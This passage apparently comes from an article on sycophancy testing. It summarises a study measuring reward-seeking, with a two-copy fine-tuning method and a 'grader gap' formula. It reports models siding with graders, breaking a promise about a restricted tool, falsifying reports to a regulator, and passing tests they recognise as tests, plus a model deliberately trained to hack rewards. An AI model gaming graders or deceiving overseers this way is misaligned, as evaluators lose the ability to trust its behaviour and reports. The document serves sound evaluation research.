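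The comparison works only if the live test measures the behaviour, which OpenAI's A/B test in April 2025 did not. OpenAI then rolled back to a March model that was itself too sycophantic, so a developer also needs an approved earlier version to return to. A withdrawal rule could require the developer to restore that version if the live rate exceeds the offline limit for two days, or if one severe case occurs. Without such a rule, decision-makers will be weighing the fault against popular features already in use.

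### Tests the model can recognise

All of these measures can fail together if a model behaves well whenever it expects to be graded. Højmark, Scheurer and colleagues at Apollo Research and OpenAI studied this in *Measuring Reward-Seeking by Instilling Contrastive Beliefs* (2026). They define *reward-seeking* as basing behaviour on beliefs about what a grader rewards. In one of their examples, a user asked a model for a random odd number, but a stray block of text suggested that the grader rewarded even ones. The model reasoned about the grader and answered 4.

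A model can act on its beliefs about what the grader rewards without mentioning them, so counting mentions in its reasoning is a poor measure of their influence. Telling the model in a prompt what the grader rewards is also unreliable, because the model may not believe the claim. Højmark and colleagues instead fine-tuned the model on invented papers, news articles and textbooks that presented the claim as fact.

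They made two copies of each model. One copy learned that graders reward list comprehensions, a compact way of writing loops in the programming language Python, and that another authority prefers ordinary for-loops. The other copy learned the reverse. The other authority was the user, OpenAI's leadership or, as a control, a fictional EU regulation. The measure is the *grader gap*,

$$\text{gap}=\text{rate}_f(G_f,D_{\neg f})-\text{rate}_f(G_{\neg f},D_f),$$

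where *f* is the use of comprehensions, *G* is what the grader prefers and *D* is what the other authority prefers.

Suppose a model uses comprehensions 60% of the time by default, and the grader's preference shifts this by 20 points and the developer's by 5. The first copy uses them 60 + 20 − 5 = 75% of the time and the second 60 − 20 + 5 = 45%, a gap of 30 points. The default rate cancels out, as does any tendency to use comprehensions just because the documents mention them. The gap would also be near zero if the grader and developer had equal influence, so a gap near zero does not show that the model ignores graders.

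Højmark and colleagues applied this to successive versions of a model from an OpenAI o3 reinforcement-learning run that trained capabilities but not safety. On three features of coding style, the model increasingly sided with the grader as training went on. When the documents set two other authorities against each other, the model's preference for one over the other stayed small. Training had therefore made the model more responsive to graders in particular.

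They then tested honesty. In one scenario, the model has to promise a supervisor that it will not use a restricted tool, and later cannot finish its task without it. One copy of the model had learned that graders reward finishing by any means while OpenAI's leadership demands honesty, and the other had learned the reverse. Early in training, what the copies had learned made little difference to their behaviour. Late in training, whether the model kept its promise depended much more on what it believed the grader rewarded. The result was similar in a second scenario, where the model faces negative consequences unless it falsifies reports to a regulator.

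To check the method, Højmark and colleagues used models whose tendencies they knew. Redwood Research, a safety organisation, had trained a version of the open model gpt-oss-120b to hack rewards. That version's gap on list comprehensions was 86 points, compared with 33 for the unmodified model. A weaker reward hacker based on Kimi K2.5 changed much less, as Redwood expected. Højmark and colleagues also trained three models to please the user, the grader or OpenAI's leadership. In one of four coding tests, which used short Python tasks, each model favoured the authority it was trained to please.

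These checks make the measure credible, but the main result comes from one training run, and the models had not yet had the safety training that precedes a release. One set of documents may also be more convincing than the other. The results therefore do not show that released models keep promises only for a grader's benefit.

The finding still affects how a developer should read a sycophancy test. A model trained with a sycophancy penalty may have learned to correct users or that graders dislike flattery. Both versions do well on a test they can recognise as one, even if it was kept out of training. To distinguish them, a developer can include ordinary user conversations that give no sign of grading, or adapt the two-copy method by giving one copy documents in which graders reward agreement and the company wants honesty, and the other copy documents in which the reverse is true.

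If the gap is large, another penalty may not close it. Højmark and colleagues warn that training against misbehaviour may change only the model's beliefs about what graders reward. They recommend auditing models for reward-seeking during training, when a developer can still change the reward or return to an earlier version.
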